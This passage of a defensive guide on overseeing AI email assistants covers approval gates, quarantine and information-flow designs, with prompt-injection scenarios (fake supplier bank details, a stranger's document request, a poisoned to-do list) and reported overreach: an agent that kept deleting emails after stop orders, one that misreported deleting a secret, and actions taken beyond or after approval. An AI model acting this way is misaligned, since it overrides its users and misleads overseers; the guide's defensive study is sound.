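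Even then, many office assistants will probably fall outside it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The listed high-risk areas don't include filing mail or arranging meetings, though they could well include sorting job applications that arrive by email.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify, because the same product can do both kinds of work. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer wouldn't help if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Under the amended Act, a firm that repurposes an ordinary assistant for a high-risk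 use the vendor did not intend can become the system's provider and take on heavier duties.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits agents. It assumes that a person can follow the system's behavior in real time and halt or reverse it, but an email can't be reversed once it has reached a stranger. The Act also requires the provider to design and explain oversight measures, but on their reading it doesn't clearly require the customer to put those measures into practice. The customer's firmest duty is to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority.

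Baum and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that rules written in advance, combined with inspection and triggers that call a person in, can satisfy the Article. No court has yet ruled on this, and a firm that wants to protect its supplier payments this year can't wait for a ruling.

### The case that oversight makes things worse

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents and identifies two flaws that go beyond their wording.

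People mostly can't do what human oversight policies ask of them. They follow bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice, and they keep deferring even after training and explicit instructions to check. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer can increase people's trust in wrong answers.

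The second flaw follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a bad system look safe and moves the blame to whoever was operating it. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the companies behind the system also pointed to the people using it. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. A vendor would do something similar if it advertised an assistant that handles email unsupervised, but its terms made the user responsible for checking every action.

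Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. People have caught automated systems' errors in some settings, and Green himself cites a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues ask critics not to dismiss oversight before anyone has settled what effective oversight is. Their reply is modest, since it shows only that people can catch such errors.

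A better reply is that overseeing an agent in an inbox is a different task. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Nobody can check the answer at the time, and the algorithm may predict better than its overseer. The office manager can phone a supplier to find out whether it has changed banks. She also knows what she asked the agent to do, which is often all she needs to recognize when it has overreached. This is a reason to expect people to do better with some inbox decisions, though only experiments on reviewers can show whether they do.

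Green still wants algorithms to be supervised. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review. He leaves open how much oversight could improve with better design, but he thinks it is promising to have people reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

But he also argues that even perfect oversight could make a system that nobody should use look respectable. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal has a similar risk, because written rules and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre". They claim only that their account makes the pretense easier to recognize.

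Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. Green argues that if the court wouldn't have allowed the score without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight. A business owner who would never let an AI assistant change bank details alone should likewise ask what evidence she has that a confirmation box makes it safe. If she has none, she can keep the assistant from changing bank details and have it prepare a note for the person who phones suppliers.

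### A checklist for inbound content

The theories are abstract, but they suggest five questions to ask about any consequential action that an unsolicited item might lead to:

1. Does the reviewer know the exact action, and which item prompted it?
2. Can she judge it?
3. Does she have enough time?
4. Can she refuse before the action takes effect?
5. Does something outside the model enforce her refusal?

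The first question adds an input that Article 14 leaves out, the source of the instruction. "Send the staff contact list to this address" is a routine step if the office manager asked for it, but alarming if the idea came from a stranger's invitation. To judge the action, she needs relevant knowledge and the authority to decide. The questions about time and timing concern whether she can use that authority in practice. The last question is included because a refusal that the model can ignore is a pseudo-option.

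An arrangement can pass all five checks and still fail if the reviewer doesn't care about the outcome. The checklist also covers only one action at a time, so it wouldn't reveal a pattern like the one with the declined students. An arrangement that gets a "no" can still have some value, because some mistakes are easy to repair.

Here is how three common arrangements do:

| Question | Log read the next morning | Confirmation in the agent's own words | Prompt telling the agent to ask first |
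|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the action and its source? | Yes, if the log records both | Only as the agent describes them | Only if the agent asks |
| Can judge it? | Usually | Not from the description alone | Only if the agent asks |
| Has time? | Yes | Depends on how many requests she gets | Only if the agent asks |
| Can refuse before the effect? | No | Yes | Only if the agent asks |
| Refusal enforced outside the model? | There is nothing left to refuse | Yes, if software holds the action | No |

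### A log read the next morning

Suppose the supplier's email arrives at two in the morning, the assistant updates the supplier's payment details, and the office manager reads about the change in the log at nine. If the firm pays its suppliers at the end of the month, she has time to phone the supplier and restore the old details. If a payment went out at six, she finds out after the money has gone. A log therefore protects reasonably well against mistakes she can still reverse, such as a misfiled newsletter, but poorly against sending a document to a stranger, who can keep a copy whatever she does next.

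*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that after-the-fact review catches harm to individuals late and needs a record of the agent's actions. The software that carries out the tool calls should write that record, because an agent's own report can be wrong. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, one agent reported that it had deleted a secret that its owner could still read.

A log is most useful for finding patterns and improving the rules. If the assistant has accepted six meeting requests from salespeople in a week, the office manager can see that the instruction to accept "routine meetings" was too vague.

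### A confirmation in the agent's own words

Suppose the assistant does stop and asks, "Update the supplier's details as requested?" The question is accurate, but it leaves out that the details are a bank account, what the new number is, and that the request came from an email she hasn't read.

Even if the software would have obeyed a refusal, her approval fails the tracking test because it doesn't depend on who owns the account. If the account had belonged to a criminal, she would have seen the same sentence and probably given the same answer. The model also wrote its question after reading the email, so the sender may have influenced how the request looks to her.

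To fix this, ordinary software should take the old and new account numbers from the tool call and show them to her with the email. The agent's explanation can still help, since a raw tool call may be hard for her to read, but it shouldn't be all she sees.

### A prompt telling the agent to ask first

The simplest form of oversight is an instruction such as "check with me before you delete anything". In February 2026, an instruction like this failed for Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox.

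When she connected the agent to her real inbox, which was much larger, it began deleting messages without asking. She ordered it to stop, but it kept going. Krebs on Security (2026) described the screenshots she posted of those orders. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on 23 February, adding that she had to run to her Mac mini to halt it. Reports differ on the damage. TechBriefly reported more than 200 deleted emails, while LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* described hundreds of emails deleted and archived.

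According to Dataconomy, the size of the inbox triggered a process that removed her safety instruction. LatestLY called the process "compaction", which generally means condensing earlier parts of a model's context to make room for more. If so, the agent no longer had the instruction it was supposed to follow. No attacker was involved, so this was a case of overreach.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person who intervenes after the agent has started may be too late. Yue's orders to stop had the same weakness as her original instruction, because both were messages that worked only if the agent acted on them. She had to go to the computer to stop it.

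This is one incident, known mostly from her own posts, and it doesn't show how often such instructions fail. They are still worth giving, because models overstepped much less often in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests when given a stated sign-off rule. But when the instruction fails, the user isn't asked for approval and may not find out until the messages are gone. If deletions matter, the email software has to block them until she approves, regardless of what instructions the model has received or lost.

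Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check easy. Yue spent weeks using a test inbox, which was a sensible check of this kind. It showed that the agent would ask when the inbox was small, but not that she could stop it if it didn't ask. An office manager can test whether she can stop her own agent by running it on dummy messages and trying to halt it from her phone.

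## Approval gates that hold an action until a person decides

An approval gate holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. Summer Yue had told her agent to wait, but the software deleted her messages without requiring her answer. With a gate, the model could request a deletion any number of times, but no messages would be deleted until she approved.

Every gated action interrupts someone, so a firm has to choose which actions are worth an interruption. It also has to make sure that each approval covers only what the reviewer saw.

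### Choosing which actions to gate

The obvious starting point for deciding which actions to hold is what each action does. For a study of ordinary users, Yan sorted actions into four groups: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

Reading a file doesn't change or disclose anything, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security teams, gives a reason to include the group for private information. A reviewer who controls outgoing messages can't undo the reading of a sensitive record, and the information may still get out by another route that has no gate. If the assistant doesn't need the payroll folder, removing its access is better than asking about each file.

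The next consideration is whether the action can be undone. A document sent to a stranger cannot be recalled. The number of items affected also matters, because one misfiled message is easy to restore but three thousand could take days. OpenAI suggests asking for an agent's "maximum completed effect," meaning the most consequential outcome it can produce before it needs another independent decision. This question suits an inbox, where many small actions without a gate can add up to a large one.

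Actions that affect outsiders should require approval even when the sums are small, because they can commit the firm. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, so a gate that checks only those could let the renewal through, even though it is a new contract and nobody gave the agent the task of signing contracts.

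Finally, an approval gate can be less strict when the agent has worked only from the office manager's own words, provided the software tracks where the agent's material came from.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientists that bases its approval requirements on location. Its agents can read logs and documents and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory and before submitting any job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The developers added the rule about other folders after trying out the system, because an edit there could change the agent's own permissions.

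A mail-forwarding rule in an office account looks routine, but it can disclose every message that arrives from then on. The office manager should require a person's approval before the assistant changes forwarding, sharing settings or its own permissions, even when the change looks minor.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb for deciding whether an agent needs a gate at all. It lists three properties:

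- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these. If it needs all three and can't start a fresh session with an empty context, it should not work autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

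An ordinary inbox assistant has all three properties, and Meta's example is an email agent. Designers can remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or B by giving it nothing sensitive to read. They can restrict C by letting it send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

Trusting known senders won't help with the supplier's email, since fraudsters pose as suppliers the office manager already trusts. Restricting C would be safer. The assistant can read the email, find the supplier's record and compare the account numbers, but the software holds the update until somebody has phoned the supplier and approved the change. The office manager could also remove B by keeping the assistant out of the supplier records and having it write her a note.

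The stranger's invitation asks for a document, and the danger is that the assistant will find it and send it. If the session that handles invitations has no access to the shared drive, the assistant can answer the stranger but has no document to attach. The session can still read the user's private calendar, so this doesn't completely remove its access to private data. A list of trusted recipients would also stop the document from going out, as long as the software compares whole addresses. The hidden request in the invoice campaign gave an address that only resembled one belonging to the company's accounts payable department, so an exact list would not have contained it.

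The rule handles the colleague's to-do list less well. If only colleagues can edit the file, the office manager might reasonably count it as trusted. The agent then has only B and C, so the rule would let it cancel the cleaning contract and send the new price list to every client without approval. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule addresses injection, so a firm that also wants protection from overreach has to require approval based on an action's consequences, whoever wrote the file.

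The rule's reliance on sessions is another weakness. If an assistant saves a summary of the stranger's invitation and reads it the next day, it carries the stranger's influence into a session that began with an empty context. Meta also admits that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. Much of an inbox assistant's work happens in the background, where Meta says the rule fits badly because approval is disruptive or ineffective.

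### What a sound gate does

Suppose the assistant has read the supplier's email and requests the change of account number. A sound gate would handle the request in six steps:

1. Software outside the model intercepts the tool call. The assistant must have no other way to make the change. If it can also open the supplier list as a spreadsheet, the gate protects very little.
2. The gate shows the real action and its source, here both account numbers and the supplier's email.
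3. The gate refuses by default. If the reviewer closes the window, or nobody answers, the record stays as it was.
4. The software records the decision, including who decided, what they saw and what changed afterward.
5. The approval applies only to those exact details. If one digit of the account number changes, the assistant has to ask again.
6. The approval expires, and it works only once.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) works out several of these steps for AI agents that use a web browser. The card takes the recipient, amount and file from the pending action, never from the agent's description of it. It shows the user whether those details came from her instruction or from the page the agent was reading. The card appears in a part of the browser that web pages can't alter. Just before the action runs, the software checks that the action is still the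 one she approved.

An email program could do the same, using as its protected area a window that neither the assistant nor an incoming message can write to.

The time limit and the number of reviewers can depend on the stakes. A sample Microsoft policy for agent developers requires two approvals to delete a user's record and sets a time limit of 30 minutes. Two approvals would also suit a change of bank details, since one person could phone the supplier while the other checks the number against the email. Thirty minutes may be too short if the finance director is in meetings all morning, but an expired request does no harm if the assistant can make it again.

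OpenAI recommends logging the person who started the task, the agent, the action and its destination, the approvals, and the result. It also advises firms to remove or minimize sensitive content, because a log full of private emails is itself a risk.

Tying an approval to the exact details of an action matters because agents have, in practice, executed actions that differed from the ones approved. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) counted 17 such security flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products.

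Approvals can also go out of date. An office manager might approve the new account number at 10:00, hear from the real supplier at 10:05, and withdraw her approval before the assistant has made the change. Santos-Grueiro tested this with software projects. Three models fixed bugs and prepared to publish the results, and the owner then withdrew permission. A publishing service that checked only whether the files were unchanged published them anyway in all twelve cases, while one that rechecked the permission at the moment of publishing blocked publication every time.

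The models did not reliably detect the change themselves. In a separate set of tasks, all five models tested usually completed the work without valid permission unless they were notified, even when they could have looked up the current status. Timely notice prevented nearly all of these actions for three of the models and fewer for the other two.

But a refusal didn't have to end the work. In eleven of twelve cases where the service had refused a withdrawn release, the agents instead published to a test site, which they had separate permission to use and which their instructions named as the fallback. Similarly, when the gate refuses a new account number, an office assistant's fallback could be to add "phone the supplier" to the office manager's task list.

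### What reviewers do with better screens

A gate can pass all these tests and still let a bad action through because the reviewer approves it. The best evidence on how much the approval screen matters comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which studies requests that look harmless on their own. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

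Hossain and colleagues split 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were harmful.

| Screen | What it showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
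| Exact details | The description and the full tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | The details, the user's original restriction and every earlier step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence-based | The same facts as the full log, arranged around a statement of the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The consequence-based screen showed the exact transfer and the user's restriction, word for word. Directly above the buttons, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't indicate whether the transfer would break the restriction. People could open and check the recorded steps behind this information.

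Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Harmful approvals fell from 55.0 to 32.5 percent when people had the full log. The further gain from arranging the facts is uncertain. People with the consequence-based screen decided about five seconds faster than people with the log and, after statistical adjustment, approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. A plain log of what the assistant read and did is still worth asking for if that is all an office manager can get.

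Better screens had drawbacks. People refused about one legitimate request in seven with the consequence-based screen, compared with one in twelve with the conventional prompt. They also took twice as long and reported a heavier workload. Ten approvals a day would take just under three minutes longer, which seems worthwhile for supplier payments but not for filing newsletters.

Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, the consequence-based screen did no better than the log, and people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of steps. They didn't register their analysis in advance, and their volunteers faced far more harmful requests than office workers would. They expect habit to become the main danger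 when harmful requests are rare.

The same record-keeping software also blocked actions automatically. In tests with two small, older models, unauthorized actions went ahead in 52 of 120 runs with one model and 58 with the other. When the software refused anything that broke the user's restriction or that it couldn't check, the numbers fell to 6 and 7. With this blocking, each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Hossain and colleagues conclude that software should block what it can decide and leave the uncertain cases to people. Someone has to state the restriction before such a block can be used.

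### When most standing rules say "ask"

A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a whole class of actions. It is appealing for an inbox because the office manager can decide once, when she isn't busy, rather than with an urgent email in front of her.

Yan tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, covering an inbox, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participants had set. The other seven overreached, for example by buying a lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was traveling. One group approved or refused each action individually. For a second group, a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. A third group first wrote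 four standing rules, one for each of Yan's categories, and then decided only the cases their rules left open.

The group with standing rules did worst, blocking about 40 percent of the overreaching actions on average. People who decided every action blocked 59.6 percent, and people who had the model's help blocked 53.9 percent. The gap between the rules and case-by-case approval was 20.1 percentage points after adjustment. The gap between the rules and the model was 14.5 points, but it was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

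The rules blocked so little because most of them left the decision to the participants, who set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask," 16 to "never" and only 10 to "allow." The "ask" rules produced prompts for 199 overreaching actions, and participants approved 133 of these (66.8 percent). People who were prompted about every action approved only 40.3 percent of the same kinds of action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the rules group, 15 ran automatically and participants approved the other 133.

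The reason people in the rules group said yes so often is less clear. People who had set "never" for private data received no prompts about it, so part of the difference may be that those who did receive them were more permissive to begin with. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because actions stopped by "never" rules count as blocked. People may have relaxed because they felt their rules were already protecting them, but this is a guess that Yan's study was not designed to test.

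Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. All 31 people in the rules group who received a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it, and many travelers would welcome the call. Yan counts it as overreach because it wasn't part of the task, but a user who says yes has agreed to extend the task. Approvals are harder to defend this way when participants had said, before the simulated day began, that the assistant should never take the action. The rules group received prompts about 56 overreaching actions of this kind and approved 24 of them.

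Every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked no useful work. People could not have known this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of 35 chose "ask." In the other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

The standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. Once Yan included the time spent writing the rules, total time fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, and that difference could be due to chance. The savings would probably grow over months of use. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so an office manager's confidence in her own rules is poor evidence that they work.

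The simulation lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment ended. The gap between rules and case-by-case approval was slightly larger in the original random groups, at 25 points, so the later recruits are unlikely to have produced the result. A more serious limitation is that the four categories were very broad, because "Ask" is a sensible answer to a question as vague as whether an assistant may send information.

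An office manager can write narrower rules. "Never change a supplier's bank details" is easy to commit to because such changes are rare, and "never send the staff contact list outside the firm" is nearly as easy. Yan suggests that software could help by previewing which kinds of action an "ask" rule would refer to the user. After several similar approvals, it could also propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one regular recipient while still asking about new ones.

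### Approving a plan, one action or a bounded class

People can give approval at different levels of detail. The office manager might approve a plan for a whole task, a single action, or a limited class of actions that includes future ones.

Approving a plan takes the fewest decisions. She could ask the assistant to move Thursday's meeting, read its plan to write to the four attendees and update the calendar, and approve both steps at once. Her approval protects her better if software enforces it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a check that compares each tool call with the approved task, including the kind of tool, the particular resources and the number of items. If the assistant tries to write to a fifth person, the software blocks the call or asks for clarification.

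A plan is most trustworthy when the assistant writes it before reading anything from outsiders. If the assistant plans after opening a stranger's invitation that asks for a document, sending the document may appear as one reasonable-looking step among six, and the person approving the plan may not notice that the stranger requested it. That person also can't approve much in advance when the task is "deal with the supplier's email," because the email determines what the task involves.

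Approving each action separately is the most exact kind of gate. It suits the change of bank details, where she needs to see one number and make one phone call. It is worse at catching harm that builds up over several steps, as in the auditor example, and it requires her attention every time. If she had to approve twenty routine replies a day, she would soon look for a way to stop the prompts.

Many products offer an "always allow" button on approval prompts. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Options, Not Clicks* that a user who clicks it when an agent is about to email a brochure to a customer may have permitted every future email, to anyone, with any attachment. Of the 16 people in their study, 13 said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

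Their alternative, ConLeash, lets people approve a bounded class of actions. It describes each tool call by where the material comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does. Before the agent emails the brochure, the user chooses which files it may attach and who may receive them. Later calls within those limits go through without a prompt. If the agent tries to attach a different kind of file or write to someone new, ConLeash prompts the user again. Users can also prohibit actions in plain language, and no later approval overrides those prohibitions.

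People chose "always allow" in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3 percent when the button covered a whole tool. Earlier approvals covered 41.9 percent of the agent's calls, so those calls needed no prompt. Yan's participants also rarely made lasting choices when the categories were broad. But Li and colleagues had only 16 participants, more than half of whom used AI agents daily, and their figures measure how people set permissions, not how many harmful actions they refused.

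Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six software developers. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had previously approved. A plain "always allow" setting detected none because it doesn't check the details of each call. On a larger set of partly artificial test cases built by the researchers, ConLeash caught 99.4 percent of the calls that should have been stopped and let 98.3 percent of the harmless ones through.

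ConLeash relies on a language model to describe each call, so a wrong description can cause a missed prompt or an unnecessary one. Describing a call took 4.7 seconds on average, although storing earlier results could shorten this. ConLeash can't express a time limit such as "allow this for today." It also couldn't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events," because it had no way to represent an external address, though it could enforce rules that named the permitted domain. An office manager using such a tool would therefore do better to write "only send to addresses at our own domain" than "don't send outside the firm." ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote, and the failures came from vague ones such as "don't touch my photos."

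In Santos-Grueiro's design, a person can approve a class of actions with one rule, and each approval is still tied to exact details. The software records the rule's full scope and derives from it a separate approval for each exact action. Reviewers can then see in the log which rule allowed a particular email, and withdrawing the rule stops the next email it would have allowed. OpenAI also advises firms to prefer grants that expire to permanent ones, and to review the task again after approving anything beyond its original limits.

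It makes sense for the office manager to approve a bounded class of actions for confirming meetings with people she already works with, and a plan for tidying her own files. The supplier's new account number should need its own approval every time, because an earlier approval is no evidence that this email is genuine. The stranger's request for a document should also need its own approval every time.

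### What commercial assistants have offered

Few buyers get to choose among all these designs. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals, mostly from academic research, and tested five commercial agents in late May and early June. These were two chatbots (Claude and ChatGPT), two agents that work on a user's computer (Claude Cowork and Codex), and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. Using a test account for each agent, they tried the same kinds of task under every available setting, then revoked access and tried again.

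Most users had to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer that they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser, so it could open Gmail there without asking, although chat mode needed permission to do so. Codex had an automated reviewer that users could switch on or off, but only for all tools at once.

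Claude's settings for connected accounts were "Always allow," "Needs approval" and "Blocked." The most worrying result for an office was that Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even with "Needs approval" selected. The browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval, and Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They had asked for an email, so the inference was reasonable and the draft did no harm. But a user who chose "Needs approval" would expect to be asked every time, and the only way to prevent automatic approval was to block the tool.

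Revoking permission was also a problem. Claude Cowork did not carry folder permissions over into new sessions, but old sessions kept them, so they would still apply if someone reopened one. The researchers found no way to remove these permissions within the app.

Michael and Roesner checked whether the 21 research proposals took little effort to set up, defined their rules precisely and enforced them with predictable software rather than another model's judgment. Several achieved two of these, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, which most of the commercial products allowed.

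By August, agents for programmers had finer controls. Yan describes Claude Code as having allow, ask and deny rules for particular tools, folders, web domains and some inputs, which the application itself enforces. Codex combined its approval modes with fixed policies and a restricted environment on the user's computer. An office manager is unlikely to use either for her mail. The five products change quickly, and nobody appears to have published a retest of them since July, so she would learn most by repeating the researchers' test on her own assistant. She can require approval for drafting and sending, ask it to email a colleague, and see whether it stops at each step.

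## Quarantine of unsolicited content

Quarantine limits what the assistant reads, so it works earlier than an approval gate, which stops an action after the assistant has read a message and decided what to do. Message quarantine keeps an incoming item from the assistant until someone releases it. Model quarantine lets an isolated model read the item but hides the text from the model that chooses actions.

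Most firms already have some message quarantine in their spam filter. Model quarantine has to be built into the assistant, so an office manager can only ask the vendor whether a product has it.

### Which messages to hold

A mail system can hold an item because the sender has never written before, because the message fails sender authentication, or because the content looks suspicious. In the supplier fraud, a first-contact rule holds the email if it comes from a lookalike address. If the email carries the supplier's real address but came from elsewhere, it should fail SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the standards that let a receiving server check whether a message came from the domain it names. Content filters look for signs of phishing and malware, and may miss an email that contains only two polite sentences and an account number.

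None of these rules reliably catches an email sent from the supplier's own account after criminals have taken it over, because the sender is known, the authentication succeeds and the text is ordinary. The security vendor Adaptive Security points out that authentication confirms the path a message took, not the safety of its request. Research designs have the same gap. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) presents an agent built around a list of trusted contacts and websites, and explicitly excludes attacks that compromise a trusted source.

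Whatever rule is used to quarantine content, it has to keep the assistant from reading what is held. A service such as Mails.ai marks suspicious email but still delivers it, so the assistant can read it. A junk folder has the same problem if the assistant can search it.

### Who releases a message, and on what evidence

In Microsoft 365, the reason for holding a message determines who can release it. By default, recipients can release spam, ordinary phishing, and messages that seem to impersonate a person or a domain. Only an administrator can release malware and high-confidence phishing. Microsoft's *How to configure quarantine permissions and policies* recommends requiring recipients to ask an administrator to release ordinary phishing.

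The stricter arrangement suits an office with an assistant, and it should probably cover impersonation too. A fake supplier email could easily count as impersonation, and an office manager expecting an invoice has a reason to let it through.

Before deciding, she can preview the message with its links disabled and examine its headers, the technical record of its route. She can spot a crude fake this way, but she can't confirm that the supplier has changed banks. For that she needs evidence the sender doesn't control, such as a call to the supplier's number on file. Microsoft logs who released each message, which helps if the decision was wrong.

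A release means only that the message is fit to read, so the change of account number still needs its own approval.

### Invitations and shared files

Google Calendar has a built-in first-contact rule. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three settings, which automatically add every invitation, only those from known senders, or only those the user has answered by email. Known senders are people in the user's contacts or organization and anyone the user has interacted with before.

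Under the middle setting, Google keeps the stranger's invitation off her calendar but still emails it to her. The setting therefore protects an assistant that reads only the calendar, but one that also reads her mail will find the same note and its request for a document.

A sender becomes known after a single interaction. An automatic reply from the assistant may well count, since it comes from the office manager's account. The stranger's next invitation would then go straight onto her calendar. She should check her contacts for people only the assistant has answered.

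Shared files need a separate acceptance step. Microsoft can quarantine malware in its shared drives, but a to-do list can mislead an assistant without containing any. An office can give the assistant access to a single folder, into which the office manager copies files after looking at them. A copy is safer than a link because later edits to the original, like those that misled an agent in *Agents of Chaos*, don't change the copy.

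### The cost of holding messages

Every first-contact rule delays some legitimate mail. Mount Holyoke, an American college, made the known-senders setting its default in December 2025, and its *Manage Google Calendar to block spam* tells users they can change it if they worry about missing invitations. *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, from the scheduling service Calendly, warns customers that people booking for the first time may have to confirm a meeting before it appears on their calendars. Microsoft permanently deletes quarantined messages after a set period, so the firm may lose a customer if a release request goes unanswered.

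Reviewing the queue also takes attention. If thirty new people write to a sales inbox each day, a strict first-contact rule requires thirty decisions before the assistant has done any work. In Microsoft's system, an administrator approves or denies each release request, and in a small firm the administrator may be the office manager. She would be answering release prompts instead of approval prompts, and she would have less information to go on, because nobody yet knows what the assistant would do with the message.

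A better arrangement is to let new senders' emails reach the user's inbox as usual but hide them from the assistant until she passes them on. Her mail isn't delayed, and she makes a decision only when she wants help with a message.

### How an isolated model reads the supplier's email

Model quarantine began with a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, expected approval prompts to fail because people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He suggested splitting the assistant in two. Suppose the office manager says, "Update the supplier's record from their latest email." His design would work like this:

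1. The privileged model, which has the tools and sees only her request, asks for the latest email from the supplier.
2. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, fetches the email and stores it under a placeholder name. The privileged model sees the name but not the text.
3. The privileged model asks for the new account number. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores its answer under a second placeholder.
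4. The privileged model tells the controller to put the contents of the second placeholder into the supplier's record.

If the email contained a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, it would reach only a model that can't forward anything. But the fraud works without one, because the false account number passes through all four steps and ends up in the record.

Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this flaw in the 2025 paper that introduced the CaMeL design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) repeats their example, in which a user asks an agent to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. Anyone who can alter the notes can redirect the document without changing any step of the plan.

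In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program before any model reads the email. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. The firm can set a rule that the assistant may change bank details only to a value from a trusted source. The new account number came from the email, so the interpreter stops the update, and the assistant can ask the office manager about it.

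Somebody has to write and maintain such rules, and Willison says he has trouble thinking through security policies even after two decades in application security. He also called his earlier design "pretty bad" because it was complicated to build and would make assistants worse to use.

### Labels and the rules that use them

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that makes this tracking more precise by attaching two labels to each piece of data. One marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), depending on whether an attacker could have influenced it. The other lists the people who may read it.

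When the assistant combines data, software calculates the new labels. Combining trusted and untrusted data produces untrusted data, which Costa and colleagues write as T ⊔ U = U. A summary of nine of the office manager's notes and one stranger's email is untrusted. Under the second label, only people who may read every source may read the result. If the office manager and the finance director may read the payroll file, and the office manager and her deputy may read the staff rota, only the office manager may read a summary of both.

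Two policies use these labels:

- **Trusted action.** The software allows a consequential action only if the planning model chose it without having read anything untrusted. Details that matter, such as the recipient of a message, must be trusted as well.
- **Permitted flow.** The software lets data out only if every recipient is one of its permitted readers.

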